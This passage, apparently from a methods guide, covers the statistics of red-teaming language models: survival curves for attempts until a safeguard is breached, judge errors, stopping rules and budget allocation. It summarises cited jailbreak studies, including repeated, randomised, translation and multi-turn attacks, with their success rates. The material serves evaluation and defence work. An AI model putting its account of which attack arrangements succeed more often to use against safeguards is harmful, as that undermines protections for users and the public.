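Even these limits are probably too narrow, because Greenwood's formula underestimates the true variance in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. The limits also apply to only one point on the curve at a time. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* simulated 1,000 samples of 200 survival times each and calculated 95% limits at every point over a fixed range. The true curve stayed inside the limits over the whole range in only 38.8% of the samples. A claim about the entire curve requires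 a wider band designed for that purpose.

Published curves should also list the number of goals still under test at several budgets. Readers can sometimes infer this number from the width of the confidence interval, as *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data From Published Survival and Competing Risks* explains, but they need to know which formula produced the interval, and a published image is seldom sharp enough to infer it accurately at each step of the curve.

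### Mishandling the unbreached goals

The eight goals give quite different results if the evaluator mishandles the ones without a breach.

| Treatment of goals without a breach | Share breached within 10 attempts | Median time to breach |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 60% | 6 |
| Drop the two that ended early | 67% | 4 |
| Count those two as surviving all ten attempts | 50% | 6 |
| Count those two as breached when they ended | 75% | 4 |
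| Drop all four | 100% | 2 |

Dropping the two goals that ended early discards the eight failed attempts made on them, which makes the system look easier to breach. Counting them as having survived ten attempts each adds twelve failed attempts that nobody made, which makes it look harder to breach. The worst error is to drop every goal without a breach, because the median then describes only the goals that were easy enough to breach.

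A similar error changed the results for a real model in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which studies an attack that randomly changes a request and retries up to 10,000 times. The paper measures each request's difficulty by a "barrier", which is minus the natural logarithm of the average chance of success per attempt. When Biroli kept the requests that never produced a breach as censored observations, the average barrier for Llama 3.1-8B was 2.75. It fell to 2.05 when he estimated the average from separate fits to each request, which left out those with fewer than three breaches. This raises the estimated typical chance of success per attempt from about 6% to 13%, making the model appear twice as easy to breach.

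### Ten attempts at 60 requests

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to repeated attempts at harmful requests. The study sent 60 HarmBench requests, 20 each from misinformation, illegal activities and general harm, to three small open-weight models. It repeated each request word for word, in a new conversation each time, until a judge model flagged a breach or ten attempts had failed. A reply counted as a breach if it complied fully, or if it refused the final goal but supplied specific steps towards it.

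| Model | Requests breached | Survival at 5 attempts | Survival at 10 attempts | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

No request dropped out before attempt 10, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate at that point equals one minus the ordinary attack success rate. The curve also shows when the breaches occurred. For Phi-3 Mini, for example, 26 of the 31 breaches occurred in the first five attempts.

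At ten attempts, Greenwood's formula gives 95% confidence intervals for survival of 0.82 to 0.98 for Llama, 0.36 to 0.61 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.87 to 1.00 for Qwen. Phi-3 Mini is clearly the weakest, but these data aren't enough to tell Llama and Qwen apart. The study's log-rank tests, a standard way to compare survival curves, gave the same result.

The published medians are inconsistent with the survival data. The median of a survival curve is the point at which half the goals have been breached, so a model that still resists 90% of requests after ten attempts can't have a median of 2. We can infer only that its median is greater than 10. Phi-3 Mini's median lies between 6 and 10, because its survival is 0.57 at attempt 5 and 0.48 at attempt 10.

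The published figures appear to be medians over the breached requests alone. In the illegal activities category, Llama was breached on one of 20 requests and has a "median" of 3, which must be the attempt at which that breach happened. According to the table's note, a dash marks rows in which more than half the requests were censored. Every Llama and Qwen row meets that condition, but the only row without a median is the one with no breaches.

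The median number of attempts across breached requests shows how quickly the attack worked when it succeeded, but it can't rank models by safety. Llama and Phi-3 Mini both score 2, although Phi-3 Mini had five times as many breaches. A model breached on only one request, at the first attempt, would score 1 and look the least safe.

### Why the pooled hazard falls

The pooled hazard covers all goals still under test, whatever their difficulty. For Phi-3 Mini, it averaged about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts and about 3% over the next five. Topol describes attempts 1 to 6 as a critical window in which the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during those attempts.

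Each attempt used the same model and request in a fresh conversation, so the model had no record of earlier attempts. The chance of a breach on a given request should therefore have been the same on the tenth attempt as on the first, and the experiment gives no reason to think that anything weakened in between. Resetting the conversation couldn't have helped, since the protocol already did that before every attempt.

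A pooled hazard can fall even when the hazard of every goal is constant. Suppose that half of 200 goals are easy, with a 50% chance of a breach per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The table shows expected values, so some counts of goals are not whole numbers.

| Attempt | Easy goals left | Hard goals left | Expected breaches | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 51.0 | 25.5% |
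| 2 | 50 | 99 | 26.0 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 25 | 98.0 | 13.5 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 97.0 | 7.2 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 6.3 | 96.1 | 4.1 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 91.4 | 1.0 | 1.1% |

The first attempt succeeds on half the easy goals and hardly any of the hard ones. With each further attempt, hard goals make up a larger share of those not yet achieved, so the pooled hazard falls toward the hard goals' hazard of 1%.

The same thing happens whenever goals differ in difficulty. A goal with chance p survives an attempt with probability 1 − p, so the average chance among the survivors is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. Rearranged, this gives

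h(t + 1) = h(t) − V(t) / (1 − h(t))

where V(t) is the variance of the chances among the goals under test at attempt t. In the example, both chances lie 0.245 from their average of 0.255, so the variance is 0.060. Dividing by 0.745 gives 0.081, and 0.255 − 0.081 is the 17.4% in the second row. A variance can't be negative, so with constant chances the pooled hazard can only fall or, if all the remaining goals are equally hard, stay level.

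*Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) gives the continuous-time version of this result. Mortgage investors call it "burnout" when early repayments from a pool of loans slow down because the borrowers most inclined to repay early have already left. The paper shows that differences between borrowers lower the pooled hazard at a rate equal to the variance of their individual hazards.

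Medical statisticians warn against the same misreading. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) describe a hypothetical trial in which half the untreated patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. If the yearly hazard of death is always 0.5 for carriers and 0.1 for non-carriers, the group's hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 as the carriers die, though no patient's own risk has changed. They conclude that a hazard describes the event rate among the survivors at each time, and generally not each individual's risk.

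Topol's categories show this sorting. Misinformation requests made up 20 of the 60 at the start. Attacks on Phi-3 Mini succeeded on 15 of these within five attempts, but on only four of the 20 requests about illegal activities. As a result, only five of the 34 requests still under test at attempt 6 were about misinformation. Requests within a category presumably differ in difficulty too, which would add to the fall.

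Topol suggests that a model with a rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions, and that one with a low, constant hazard is better for long-running applications. But the shape of the pooled hazard depends on the mix of requests, so adding 20 very easy requests to the list would make the same model's hazard fall more steeply. And since every attempt was a separate conversation, the experiment did not test how a model behaves late in a long one.

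An evaluator can check whether the hazard of individual goals is changing by continuing to attack each goal after its first breach. If hazards are constant and each of the 200 goals in the example above gets ten attempts regardless of the outcome, 25.5% of attempts should succeed at every position from first to tenth. A success rate that drifts with position would be evidence that hazards are changing. The evaluator can also use the extra attempts to estimate each goal's own chance of a breach, which shows how much the goals differ. Chouldechova and colleagues collected such data by drawing 49 responses to every request under each setting.

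### When the hazard really changes

Identical attempts in separate conversations are a special case. Human red teamers usually learn from refusals, and some automated attacks rewrite their prompts after each failure. The chance of a breach may rise as the attacker finds out what the safeguard blocks, or fall as the attacker runs out of good ideas. Biroli excludes such attacks from the barrier model, which requires every change to a prompt to come from the same random process, regardless of earlier results.

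Measuring time in strategies makes this kind of change visible. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, defines the hazard as the probability that strategy s succeeds, given that the agent has resisted the previous s − 1. Each strategy is a different plan of attack, so there is no reason to expect the hazard to be constant. To measure the effect of the attacker's language, the study fits a model that gives each harmful intent its own baseline hazard, so that differences in difficulty between intents don't distort the comparison.

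An attempt's chance of success also depends on whether it continues an existing conversation, because a language model's reply depends on all the text before it. Earlier refusals may make another refusal more likely, while building up to a request gradually may make one less likely. Testers should therefore record whether each attempt started a new conversation, and shouldn't pool the two kinds of attempt in one curve.

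An account suspension cuts the hazard to zero for an adversary who can't get another account. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a breach, an adversary who is never suspended has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. If each failure also carries a 5% chance of suspension, as in the earlier example, an adversary with one account and no replacement has about a 17% chance of success, even with no limit on attempts.

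Both numbers can come from the same log. If the evaluator treats suspended goals as censored, the Kaplan–Meier curve gives the 63% estimate, which applies to an adversary with a supply of accounts. If the evaluator instead counts those goals as permanently unbreached, the estimate is 17%. A report should state which adversary its curve describes.

### How judge errors add up

The analysis so far assumes that every breach in the log is real. But judges make mistakes, and the chance of at least one false breach grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a system that never gives a harmful answer will still appear breached in about 63% of 100-attempt runs (1 − 0.99^100).

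Two error rates determine the effect. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaches that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. For a single attempt with a true chance p of a breach, Chouldechova and colleagues give the probability q of a flag as

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If the chance and the error rates are the same at every attempt, the probability of at least one flag within k attempts follows from the usual formula:

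P(flag within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The next table applies these formulas to a judge that catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies.

| True chance per attempt | Real breach within 100 attempts | Flag within 100 attempts | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 67% | 8% |
| 1% | 63% | 85% | 48% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 91% |

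The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its flags are far less reliable when the safeguard is strong. Against a weak safeguard, nine in ten flags are correct. If the developer improves the safeguard until the true chance of success per attempt is 0.1%, more than nine in ten flags are false. The measured success rate at 100 attempts would fall only from about 100% to 67%, which would hide most of the improvement.

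Missed breaches distort the curve less than false positives do, as long as the misses are independent. A judge that misses one breach can still catch a later one, so repeated attempts partly make up for a low true-positive rate. More attempts don't correct a false positive, because a single one is enough to mark a goal as breached.

The 63% is close to a worst case for an average false-positive rate of 1%, because it assumes that all goals are equally prone to false flags. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. If a judge always wrongly flagged the replies to one goal in 100 and made no errors on the others, the average rate would still be 1%, but false flags would add only one percentage point to the success rate at any budget. An evaluator has to measure a judge's errors on each goal to find out where it falls between these extremes.

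Errors of this size could account for much of Topol's data. Llama and Qwen each gave between 550 and 600 replies, and the judge recorded six breaches for Llama and four for Qwen. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce five or six false breaches for each model. When Topol tested the judge on 749 replies from another dataset, the judge disagreed with human labels on 17.1%. The paper doesn't say how many of those disagreements were false positives, so the curves for Llama and Qwen might consist partly or entirely of judging errors. Phi-3 Mini's 31 breaches are too many for a 1% false-positive rate to explain.

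A judge's errors can distort comparisons between systems even at one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes more false negatives on one system and more false positives on the other. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive but safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They recommend measuring and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target system and, where appropriate, each attack.

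### Reviewing flagged replies

Testers usually stop working on a goal after the first flagged reply. If the flag is false, they lose the chance to discover the mistake. The log then contains one supposed breach and no later attempts, as it would after a real breach.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, counting wrong or unworkable instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts match its description of the ratings.) The 22% isn't an estimate for red teaming in general, because the number of replies varied by model and attack.

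The attack most exposed to this problem made up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. On one model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, according to the judge. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged successes that were real. After this correction, the same attack had the lowest success rate.

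That correction is a useful warning, but it can make the estimate too low. In the table row with a 1% chance per attempt, 85% of goals get a flag and 48% of flags are real, so the corrected success rate would be about 41%. The true rate is 63%. The difference comes from goals on which testers stopped at a false flag but would have found a real breach if they had continued.

The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being real, 13 flags give a 95% chance that at least one is. But precision varies by goal, and if the system never actually fails on a goal, all 13 flags would be false. Collecting more flags therefore helps mainly if a person then reads them.

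Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The researchers compared four judge models and found types of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

A better procedure is to have a person review the first flagged reply for each goal. If the flag is false, the tester marks the attempt as a failure and resumes the test at the next attempt. This takes much less work than reviewing every reply. Testing 200 goals with up to 100 attempts each produces as many as 20,000 replies, but a 1% false-positive rate gives at most about 200 false flags to read, plus one real breach for each goal where the attack succeeds. With the false flags removed, the curve for a goal with a 1% chance per attempt would reach 60% at 100 attempts, close to the true 63%, with the difference due to missed breaches.

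Unflagged replies need a spot check as well. Biroli had people label 500 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. On one small Qwen model, people labeled as harmful only 14% of the replies one judge flagged, compared with 79% of those another flagged and 88% of those both flagged. Requiring agreement removed most false positives. But people also found harm in 3% of the replies that both judges had passed (95% interval 1% to 9%). Since the judges passed more than 95% of all replies, that 3% would be more harmful replies than the two judges caught between them.

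The number of labelled replies needed to validate a judge grows with the attempt budget. At 100 attempts per goal, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can create false breaches on nearly 10% of goals. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 harmless replies without a single false flag. A clean result on 300 replies rules out only rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate would create false breaches on about 63% of goals.

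## Stopping rules and the division of an attempt budget

Red teamers normally stop working on a goal once they breach the safeguard. If they never breach it, they stop when they run out of attempts, time or ideas. The stopping rule determines what an evaluator can calculate from the log, and a formula that works under one rule can be badly wrong under another.

| Stopping rule | What the log can estimate | Main weakness |
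|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of attempts, whatever the outcome | Each goal's chance per attempt, and the time-to-breach curve up to that number | Spends attempts on goals already breached |
| The first breach or a preset limit | The time-to-breach curve up to the limit | Invites misleading averages of success per attempt |
| The r-th breach | The chance per attempt, about equally precisely for easy and hard goals | May never end against a strong safeguard |
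| Testers judge further work useless | A minimum effort for each unbreached goal | Testers give up on the hardest goals |
| A deadline | The time-to-breach curve, if testers took the goals in random order | Leaves some goals with few attempts or none |

Automated tests usually stop at the first breach or at a preset limit, which is how Menon and Cheng define the end of an iterative attack. The limit causes no problem if the evaluator keeps in the data any goals that reach it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which measures how many tokens language models need to answer questions, likewise keeps answers that hit the token cap and treats them as censored.

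The limit on attempts should count only those that reach the target. When the attacker is a language model, it sometimes refuses to write an attack. Counting that refusal as a failed attempt makes the target look more resistant than it is.

A deadline works much like a preset limit if testers take the goals in random order. If they start with the goals they expect to be easy, the ones they never get to will be harder than average, and the curve will cover only the easier part of the list.

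### Why stopping at the first breach inflates the success rate

Suppose every attempt at a goal has a 10% chance of success. A tester attacks until the first breach, estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, and repeats this process many times. A run that succeeds on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%, and one that succeeds on the second gives 50%. The average estimate over all runs is about 25.6%, more than twice the true chance.

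The lucky runs cause this. One run in ten ends at the first attempt with a rate of 100%, which already contributes 10 percentage points to the average. The 9% of runs that end at the second attempt contribute another 4.5 points, and every longer run adds a little more. If N is the number of attempts in a run, then

average of 1/N = sum over n of (1/n) × p(1 − p)^(n − 1) = −p ln(p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 2.303 / 0.9, or 0.256.

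| True chance per attempt | Average of the runs' success rates | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 times |

The inflation is greater for stronger safeguards, so it hides part of any improvement. If a developer cuts the true chance of a breach from 10% to 1%, the averaged rate falls only about 5.5-fold rather than tenfold.

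Adding more runs doesn't help, because the average settles at 25.6%. The evaluator should instead divide total breaches by total attempts. With a 10% chance of a breach per attempt, a thousand runs produce exactly 1,000 breaches in about 10,000 attempts, so this pooled ratio tends to 10%.

With few breaches, the pooled ratio is still slightly too high, because the data always end on a success. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction in 1945. If a test stops at the r-th breach, which happens on attempt n, his estimator is

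estimate of p = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

When testing stops at a set number of breaches, the last attempt is always a breach, so Haldane's estimate leaves it out of both the breach count and the attempt count. If testing stops at the fifth breach, on attempt 41, the simple ratio is 5/41, or 12.2%, and Haldane's estimate is 4/40, or 10%. The same formula works for 20 separate runs at one goal that each stop at their first breach, because joined end to end they form one run that stops at the twentieth breach. If those runs took 191 attempts in all, the estimate is 19/190, or 10%.

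Haldane's estimator, (r − 1)/(n − 1), is unbiased when r is at least 2. The probability that the r-th breach comes on attempt n is C(n − 1, r − 1) p^r (1 − p)^(n − r), where C counts the possible positions of the earlier breaches. Multiplying by the estimator turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The result is p times the probability that breach number r − 1 comes on attempt n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the estimator's expected value is p.

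For a single run that stops at its first breach, the only unbiased estimate of p, the goal's chance of being breached per attempt, is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% if it doesn't. That estimate ignores all later attempts. A single time to breach is therefore very weak evidence about p, which is a good reason to keep attacking at least some goals after they have been breached.

Pooling raises a different problem when goals differ in difficulty. Take the earlier example of 200 goals, half with a 50% chance of success per attempt and half with a 1% chance. If testers attack each goal until they succeed, the easy goals take a total of 200 attempts on average and the hard ones 10,000. The pooled ratio is then 200/10,200, or about 2%, which is the success rate per attempt of an adversary who keeps attacking each goal until it succeeds. An adversary who tries each goal once would have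 an average success rate of 25.5%.

Stopping at the first breach does not distort the time-to-breach curve, because the Kaplan–Meier estimator uses only the attempts up to that breach.

### When testers give up on the hardest goals

Human testers rarely spend their whole budget on a goal that seems hopeless. If they move on, their log records the goal as censored. Using the Kaplan–Meier estimator then means assuming that the goal would have fared like those still under test, even though those are the ones that looked easier. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because stopping a test is evidence about how it would have gone.

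The same 200 goals show how large the error can be. Suppose the team can make up to ten attempts per goal but reconsiders after two attempts on each. By then it expects to have breached 77 goals, leaving 25 easy and 98 hard goals.

| What the team does after two attempts | Estimated share breached within ten |
|---|---|
| Continues with every unbreached goal | 55% |
| Abandons half of the remaining easy goals | 50% |
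| Abandons half of the remaining hard goals | 62% |
| Abandons all of the remaining hard goals | 99.8% |

The first row gives the true figure. In the last row, only easy goals remain from the third attempt on, and testers breach half of the remaining goals at each attempt. The estimator also applies that 50% hazard to the 98 abandoned goals, so it overestimates the success rate, putting it near 100%. Testers who are good at judging which goals are hopeless therefore produce the least accurate curve.

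The estimate of attack success will instead be too low if testers drop goals they seem about to achieve, perhaps because they consider the point proved. Account suspensions can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, a provider that suspends accounts after especially dangerous requests may cut off the attempts that were closest to a breach.

An evaluator who inherits such a log can at least calculate limits on the success rate. In the last row of the table, counting every abandoned goal as unbreached at ten attempts gives 51%, and counting every one as breached gives almost 100%. The true rate must lie between them, but a range this wide isn't much use.

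A better solution is to resume attempts on a random sample of the abandoned goals. Suppose the team samples 20 of the 98 and gives each its remaining eight attempts. Each sampled goal then represents 4.9 abandoned ones. A hard goal has a 7.7% chance of a breach in eight attempts, so the team can expect about 1.5 breaches in the sample, which represent about 7.5 among all 98 abandoned goals. Adding these to the 102 goals breached outside the sample gives an estimated success rate of 55% on average, which is correct. The sample takes at most 160 attempts, compared with 784 for finishing all 98 goals.

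### Stopping when the result looks good

Optional stopping means checking results as they come in and ending the test when they are favourable. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that an attack strategy has less than a 1% chance of success per attempt on some goal. The developer needs 299 failures in a row, because if the chance were exactly 1%, all 299 attempts would fail only 4.95% of the time (0.99^299).

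Suppose the true chance of a breach is 1% per attempt, and the developer treats each breach as a fluke and restarts the count. It then has a 14% chance of getting 299 failed attempts in a row within three runs, and a 40% chance within ten. If it keeps restarting, it is certain to succeed eventually. The clean run will look like a properly conducted test to anyone who doesn't know about the earlier runs.

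Comparisons between two safeguards have the same weakness. If the safeguards are equally strong and the evaluator tests once for a difference at the 5% level, the risk of a false finding is 5%. If the evaluator instead tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%, and with twenty points it is about 25%. These figures are for normally distributed data, and success rates are approximately normal when there are many breaches.

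One remedy is to write down the stopping rule before the test, including how many times anyone will look at the results, and to adjust the significance threshold for that number of looks. The developer in the example would have to commit to a single run of 299 attempts and publish the outcome.

Alternatively, the evaluator can use a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability at one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the results after every attempt and stop for any reason, including a favourable result, and the interval remains valid.

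To build one for repeated attempts at a goal, the evaluator compares each candidate value of p with all its rivals. After n attempts and s breaches, the comparison is

M(p) = average over all θ from 0 to 1 of θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s), divided by p^s (1 − p)^(n − s)

M(p) is a ratio. Its numerator is the probability of the observed results averaged over all possible values of the true chance of success, and its denominator is their probability if that chance is p. When p is the true value, M(p) starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator therefore keeps every p for which M(p) is below 20, and with at least 95% probability this set contains the true value throughout the test.

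The freedom to stop at any point requires more data. After 300 failures and no breaches, this confidence sequence has an upper limit of 2.9%, while the ordinary limit is 1.0%. Lowering the sequence's limit to 1% takes about 980 failures with no breaches. An average that gives more weight to small values of θ would need fewer, but the evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing any results.

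Some evaluators decide when to stop based on the precision of their estimates instead of the outcomes of the attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, an open-source tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. AISI had found that fixed-budget evaluations can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do.

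Stopping once the estimate is precise enough gives an evaluator less opportunity to choose a convenient answer, but a crude version of this rule can fail when breaches are rare. The usual standard error of a success rate after n attempts is √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), which is zero when there have been no breaches. A test that stops when the standard error falls below a threshold would therefore end after one attempt if that attempt failed. A precision rule for red teaming needs a minimum number of attempts and an interval that still reflects uncertainty when no breaches have occurred.

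### What a test without a breach rules out

If testers make n attempts at one goal without a breach, the 95% upper limit on the chance per attempt is the value of p at which n straight failures would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts this is 0.99%. A convenient approximation is 3/n, which statisticians know as the rule of three.

An adversary can make more than one attempt, so an upper limit of 1% per attempt does not limit the overall chance of a breach to 1%. For m further attempts, the corresponding upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

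| Further attempts after 300 failures | 95% upper limit on the chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

After 300 failures, the data are still compatible with a 63% chance of a breach in the next 100 attempts, though the true chance may well be zero. Testers would need about 5,840 failures on that one goal to lower the limit for 100 further attempts to 5%. These limits assume that the later adversary uses the same strategy as the testers. If the judge catches only 90% of real breaches, the 1% limit on the chance of a breach per attempt rises to 1.1%.

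A team with 300 attempts can spread them over several goals instead, and a clean result then supports a different statement.

| Division of 300 failed attempts | Quantity limited | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 attempts at one goal | That goal's chance per attempt | 1.0% |
| 10 attempts at each of 30 goals | Share of goals breached within ten attempts | 9.5% |
| 1 attempt at each of 300 goals | Share of goals breached on the first attempt | 1.0% |

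The last two rows require the team to draw its goals at random from the population it wants to describe. The first row gives information about only one goal. The last row covers the population well but gives little information about the effect of persistence. If attempts always succeed on 1% of goals and never on the rest, 100 attempts at a random goal have a 1% chance of at least one success. If every attempt at every goal has an independent 1% chance, that figure is 63%. One attempt per goal can't distinguish these cases, because the expected success rate is 1% in both.

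### One budget, several arrangements

Success rates also depend on how the attempts at each goal are arranged. In the Vicuna comparison described earlier, where the ranking of two attacks reversed, Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches per goal, each with up to five revisions, to one. Its success rate fell from 64% to 16%.

The loss of restarts could account for most of that fall. If a single search has a 16% chance of success on every goal, five independent searches have a 58% chance (1 − 0.84^5), which is not far below the measured 64%. The researchers didn't test a single search of 25 revisions, which would have used as many replies as five searches of five revisions each. Such a search may never recover from a bad start, because each revision builds on the previous one.

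The success rate of the rival attack, which uses fictional scenarios, rose from 32% with one reply per goal to 66% with five. If every reply had the same independent chance of success, five replies would have given 85%, so some goals were probably much harder than others. Nguyen and colleagues ran each arrangement once and do not claim statistical significance. However, if the attacks' results are treated as independent, the two gaps of 32 and 50 points on 50 goals are more than three and almost six standard errors, respectively, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

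A stopping rule based on a lenient judge can end testing too early. In the study, after 100 attempts at the plain request for each of 50 goals, every goal counted as breached under the refusal-phrase rule, 80% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and only half under the stricter judge model. If testers had used the refusal-phrase rule to decide when to stop, they would have ended work on all 50 goals early, leaving fewer replies that might contain a real breach by the stricter judge's standard. Anyone who may want to rescore a log later should either stop on the strictest judge available or use a fixed number of attempts.

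The gap between judges was wider for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It averaged 96.0% across three models by the lenient rule and 2.7% by the stricter judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the number of parallel searches and the stopping rule as well as the limit on replies.

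In attacks that unfold over a conversation, the attacker can also use the budget to add turns, retry a turn that met a refusal, or abandon the conversation and start again. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, limited every attack to three retries per turn and ten interactions in total, with no restarts. The attacks differed substantially in how much they depended on a larger budget. An attack may therefore lead a published comparison because of more searching rather than a better method.

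### Limits chosen before sampling

Giving every goal the same limit is simple but wasteful. An easy goal may need five attempts and a hard one thousands, so a uniform limit of 100 is more than the easy goal needs and rarely enough for the hard one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate limit for each prompt and uses the results to predict how many attempts new prompts will take to produce an unsafe reply.

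For each prompt, the method predicts a lower bound L, chosen so that for about 90% of future prompts the first unsafe reply comes no earlier than reply L. This bound is much smaller than the average number of replies needed. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe reply takes 1,000 replies on average to produce one, but its 90% lower bound is only 106, because about a tenth of runs produce an unsafe reply before then.

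A model learns from a training set to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many replies it will take. Its predictions may be poor, so the researchers correct them on a separate calibration set. They limit the replies for each calibration prompt to the predicted number, up to a maximum, then decide by a weighted coin toss whether to test the prompt up to its limit or skip it. If a prompt had a one in three chance of being tested, its result counts three times, as in the random sample of abandoned goals above. The researchers use the weighted results to estimate how often a candidate bound is too high, and choose the least cautious setting whose estimated error stays within 10%.

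The coin-toss probabilities balance the many replies needed to test prompts with high limits against the variance added by large weights. Davidov and colleagues show that the best probability of testing a prompt is proportional to one over the square root of its limit, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose half the prompts have a limit of 100 replies and half have a limit of 900, with an average budget of 200 replies per prompt. The best probabilities are then 1 for the first group and 1/3 for the second. The average weight is 2, compared with 2.5 if every prompt had the same chance of being tested. With a 10% error rate, this reduces the variance of the estimated error by about a fifth, according to the paper's variance formula.

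The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data collected,

P(T ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) / n × ln(1/δ) )

Here T is a new prompt's time to the first unsafe reply, α is the accepted error (10% in the main experiments), γ is the largest possible weight and n is the number of calibration prompts. The theorem holds for any language model and any initial predictions, although bad predictions produce less informative bounds.

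The theorem assumes that the prompts, including future ones, are independent draws from the same population, so a change in what users ask can invalidate the bound. It also assumes that, given the prompt, the limit is independent of the time to an unsafe reply. The evaluator may use the prompt's text to set the limit but can't change it in response to the replies, so a tester who gives up on a goal because it looks hopeless violates this assumption. The replies to one prompt can depend on each other, so in principle the method also covers attackers who learn from refusals.

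Davidov and colleagues tested their method on real data from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences cut in half. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters completed each first half, and an automatic classifier flagged toxic completions. The uncorrected predictions gave bounds that were lower than necessary. A simpler method, which drew the limits at random without using the prompts, gave invalid and unstable bounds at small budgets. The optimised method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested, from 10 to 1,200 replies per prompt, with little variation over five runs.

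Its bounds also rose with the budget, partly because the researchers capped each limit at twice the average budget. At ten replies per prompt, no bound could exceed 20, however safe the prompt. The stated budgets exclude the training stage, which used 500 replies for each of about 50,000 prompts, or about 25 million of the roughly 30 million replies in the experiment.

Red teams with only a few hundred attack goals would have trouble using the guarantee. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and δ at 5%, the last term of the formula is 4.4 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees 85.6% coverage. With 200 attack goals, that term would be 44 points and the guaranteed coverage would fall to 46%. Actual coverage may be much higher, as it was in the experiment, but the team couldn't rely on the theorem to prove it.

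The 90% coverage is also an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that it still holds for prompts selected because they have the highest bounds. A developer who relaxed monitoring on those prompts would make this mistake.

### Moving the budget while a test is under way

In a long conversation, the early replies often show whether an attack is making progress, but a tester who fixes the limits in advance can't use that information. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, a method that allocates the budget for multi-turn tests dynamically.

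A dynamic rule can avoid the bias of informative censoring if the evaluator chooses at random which conversations continue and records the probabilities used. The probability of continuing may depend on everything said so far, as long as the random draw has no connection with what would come next. A conversation that had a 50% chance of continuing after turn five and again after turn eight counts four times if it reaches turn ten.

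A hypothetical test shows how much effort such a rule can save. After five turns, 1,000 conversations remain without a breach. In 200 of them the target has begun to cooperate, and each of these has a 30% chance of a breach by turn ten. The other 800 have a 2% chance each. Continuing all 1,000 to turn ten would produce an expected 76 breaches, but the team has the budget to continue only 300.

| Conversations continued | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimated total |
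|---|---|---|
| 300 chosen with equal chances | 3.3 | 15 breaches |
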